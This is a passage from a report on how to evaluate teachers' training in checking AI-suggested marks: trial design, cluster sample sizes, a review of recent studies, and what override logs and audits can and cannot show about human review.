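The total counts every error equally, which may be wrong for a particular decision. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the two courses are equally good. If it does more than three times as much harm, the course in suspicion is better. The difference in harm could be that large for advice to accuse a student of cheating, but hardly for homework marks.

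One teacher's improvement from 29 to 31 is also weak evidence that the training works. If she judges about three quarters of cases correctly, her score on a set of 40 will typically fall nearly three cases above or below her average by chance. An evaluator needs many teachers to distinguish a real gain of two cases from luck.

### Designing a trial

Suppose a district wants to know whether six hours of practice in judging AI-suggested marks improves teachers' decisions. Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator publicly registers the main outcome (correct decisions out of 40), the number of schools and the planned analysis. Without registration, she could measure 20 things and report whichever one improved. If the 20 results were independent, a course with no effect would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

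All the teachers then work through a first set of 40 cases and are not told which answers were right. Next, the evaluator randomly assigns whole schools to the practice course or to a comparison course. If she assigned individual teachers, those who took the practice course might explain it to colleagues in the comparison group, which would make the course look less effective than it is.

The comparison course should last as long as the practice course and come with the same pay. It could cover general AI literacy or other classroom software. If the comparison teachers got no course, any difference between the groups could come from the extra hours spent thinking about marking rather than from the practice itself. The comparison schools can take the practice course after the trial.

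After the courses, the teachers judge cases they haven't seen before. Someone who didn't teach either course should choose the cases, and two experienced markers should agree on the answers. Some of the AI's errors should be of a kind that the course didn't cover. Otherwise, a teacher who has memorised the examples will look like one who has learned to check. A few cases without AI advice would show whether the teachers have simply become better markers.

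The evaluator gives another new set of cases at least a term later, because a gain that disappears by then would hardly justify six hours of training. That test should also include cases from a changed version of the tool. After good training, the teacher in the example followed 80% of the tool's right advice and rejected 70% of its wrong advice. If an update makes the tool right on 36 of 40 cases and she keeps those habits, she will get about 32 correct, which is fewer than the tool alone and fewer than the 33 or so she would have got with her habits from before the course. She needs to notice that the tool has improved and override it less.

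Evaluators should analyse every teacher as part of the group they assigned her school to, and should try to test those who drop out of a course too. AI4T selected 1,003 teachers, but the combined analysis includes only the 736 who answered both the first and last questionnaires. If the teachers who found a course hardest leave before the final test, the average rises even if nobody has learned anything.

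### Why a trial needs many schools

Teachers in one school share a head, a marking policy and often the same students, so their scores tend to resemble one another. Ten teachers from one school therefore tell the evaluator less than ten teachers from ten schools. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the number of teachers a trial needs:

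design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of teachers per school. With ten teachers per school and an ICC of 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the trial needs almost twice as many teachers as one that randomises teachers individually.

Suppose teachers' scores on the 40 cases have a standard deviation of 5, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two correct decisions. If the teachers were independent of one another, she would need about 98 in each group. With an ICC of 0.1, she needs more:

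| Teachers per school | Design effect | Schools per group | Teachers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 28 | 140 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 19 | 190 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 15 | 300 |

Doubling the number of teachers per school from 10 to 20 means each group needs only four fewer schools but 110 more teachers. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually recruit more schools rather than more teachers per school. The ICC is also a guess until somebody measures it. If it turned out to be 0.2, the evaluator would need 28 schools of ten teachers in each group, which is more than many districts have.

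### What evaluations from 2024 to 2026 measured

AI4T is the largest completed evaluation described here, and it was well designed. It assigned schools at random in four of its five countries, and the comparison schools got the materials only afterwards. Paris and colleagues estimated effects for France, Italy and Slovenia, the three countries with enough teachers. In all three, the training clearly raised teachers' ratings of their own knowledge, their familiarity with terms such as "neural network" and their ability to recognise tools based mainly on AI. In Italy and Slovenia, it also improved their knowledge of how AI works. The effect in France was about as large but not statistically significant.

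AI4T's main outcomes were what teachers knew about AI, how they perceived it and whether they used it. A teacher who correctly says that an essay-marking program uses AI may still accept its wrong marks. The comparison schools also had no alternative course during the trial, so some of the gains could have come simply from spending time on the subject.

The other evaluations are smaller. *Fostering AI literacy in education* (Niewint-Gori, Storai and Mori, 2026) used a comparison group to study a hands-on course in Italy. *AI Academy* (Chen and Tang, 2025) reported gains in AI literacy among university instructors, though evaluating the programme's outcomes wasn't the study's aim. *Perspectives of teachers on integrating AI tools in science education* (Karousiou and Evagorou) found that science teachers were enthusiastic but worried about ethics and privacy. *Creating Space for EFL Teachers'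 Engagement with AI* found that nudges, or small prompts towards a behaviour, increased teachers' use of AI.

| Study | Participants | Design | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and colleagues | 1,003 teachers in five countries | Schools randomised in four countries | Knowledge, perceptions and use of AI |
| *Creating Space for EFL Teachers' Engagement with AI* | 138 English teachers in China | Randomised trial | Use of AI |
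| Xiao and colleagues | 87 educators in higher education | No first test or comparison group | The chatbots they built and 17,407 messages |
| Niewint-Gori and colleagues | 60 secondary teachers in Italy | Before and after, with a comparison group | Knowledge of AI and feelings about it |
| Karousiou and Evagorou | 43 science and technology teachers | Before and after, no comparison group described | Questionnaires, diaries and planned activities |
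| Chen and Tang | 25 university instructors | Before and after | Surveys, learning logs and interviews |

None of these studies lists what participants decide when a recommendation is wrong as a main measure. Xiao and colleagues come closest to observing real work, since they recorded how educators tested their chatbots and what users then did with them. But they had no test before the course and no comparison group, so they can't say what the course changed. Stanford SCALE's *Teacher Professional Development*, a research repository page, listed three studies in May 2026, but judging by their titles, all three are about using AI to train teachers.

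A trial that three economists registered in February 2026 would come much closer to what schools need. AEA RCT Registry's *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026) sets out a plan for 1,200 teachers. Half start an eight-week programme immediately and half wait. Everyone in the first group spends five weeks learning to use AI. A random half of that group then spends three weeks learning to evaluate AI outputs, find errors and apply their own judgement, while the other half learns about digital tools that don't use AI. The teachers also grade work with AI recommendations that are randomly made stricter or more lenient.

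This design can show whether training in oversight makes teachers' marks depend less on the AI's. If an essay deserves 12, for example, trained teachers might give it 11 when the AI suggests 9 and 13 when it suggests 15, while the other teachers give it 10 and 14. But trained teachers could also depend less on the AI because they have become more suspicious of it, and the registry entry has no mention of an agreed correct mark that would help distinguish suspicion from better judgement. The last test is at the end of the programme, so the trial can't show whether the skill lasts. It also randomises individual teachers instead of schools. The entry gives only the plan, under which the trial was due to finish in June 2026.

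The same economists registered a second trial, *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* (2026), in the AEA RCT Registry. It involves about 1,200 teachers, some of whom get tips on using a chatbot platform and reminders about human oversight. The main outcomes are how much teachers use the platform and what they use it for, so if a teacher followed the reminders and used it less for grading, the training could look like it had failed. The American Institutes for Research plans a randomised trial of its own training modules in the 2026–27 school year, measuring outcomes for both teachers and students.

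### What override logs can show

An override log records each recommendation, what the educator did with it and when. A district can use it to find a teacher who accepted 120 marks in ten minutes, a subject in which staff keep changing the same criterion, or a jump in overrides after a software update. If the district has also run a trial, it can compare override rates in the trained schools with those in the comparison schools.

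The log doesn't record whether an override was right. For the teacher in the 40-case example, it would show 5 overrides before training, 13 after good training and 21 after the course in suspicion. A head who took more overrides as a sign of better judgement would choose the course in suspicion, which made the teacher's judgement worse.

A low override rate doesn't prove blind acceptance either. In the Shiksha Copilot study, teachers edited only 85 of 5,542 lesson plans (1.5%) on the platform. In interviews, many said they adapted the plans in their heads or added material from colleagues and WhatsApp groups, but had no time to type the changes in. The interviews can't show how much they changed, but a district with only the platform's log would have missed these changes entirely.

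How often reviewers make edits also depends on the quality of the output and their own habits. Before teachers received the plans, subject specialists checked them in sections. They changed 4.1% of the sections in English and 94.4% of those in Kannada, mostly because the machine translation was poor. About 71% of the English edits only affected formatting, and individual specialists changed between none and 17% of the sections they checked. If a district required staff to override at least 5% of recommendations, they could meet the target by changing only formatting.

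Time stamps can show hurried approval but can't prove careful reading, since a teacher who had an essay open for ten minutes may have been away from the screen for some of that time.

The district can learn much more by auditing a sample from the log. Suppose educators accepted 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and overrode 100. An experienced colleague judges 50 of each without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. She finds that 5 of the accepted recommendations were wrong and 20 of the overrides rejected correct advice. At those rates, 810 of the accepted decisions and 60 of the overrides were correct, or 870 in all. The AI alone would have been right on 850, which includes the 810 and the 40 correct recommendations that educators overrode. Review therefore seems to have added 20 correct decisions, though with samples this small the true effect could easily be negative. The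 district should combine audits from several terms before it claims that review helps.

Even an audited log leaves out students the system never flagged. To learn about them, the district has to start with the students who later dropped out, count how many had no flag, and check whether a teacher had ever referred them for help.
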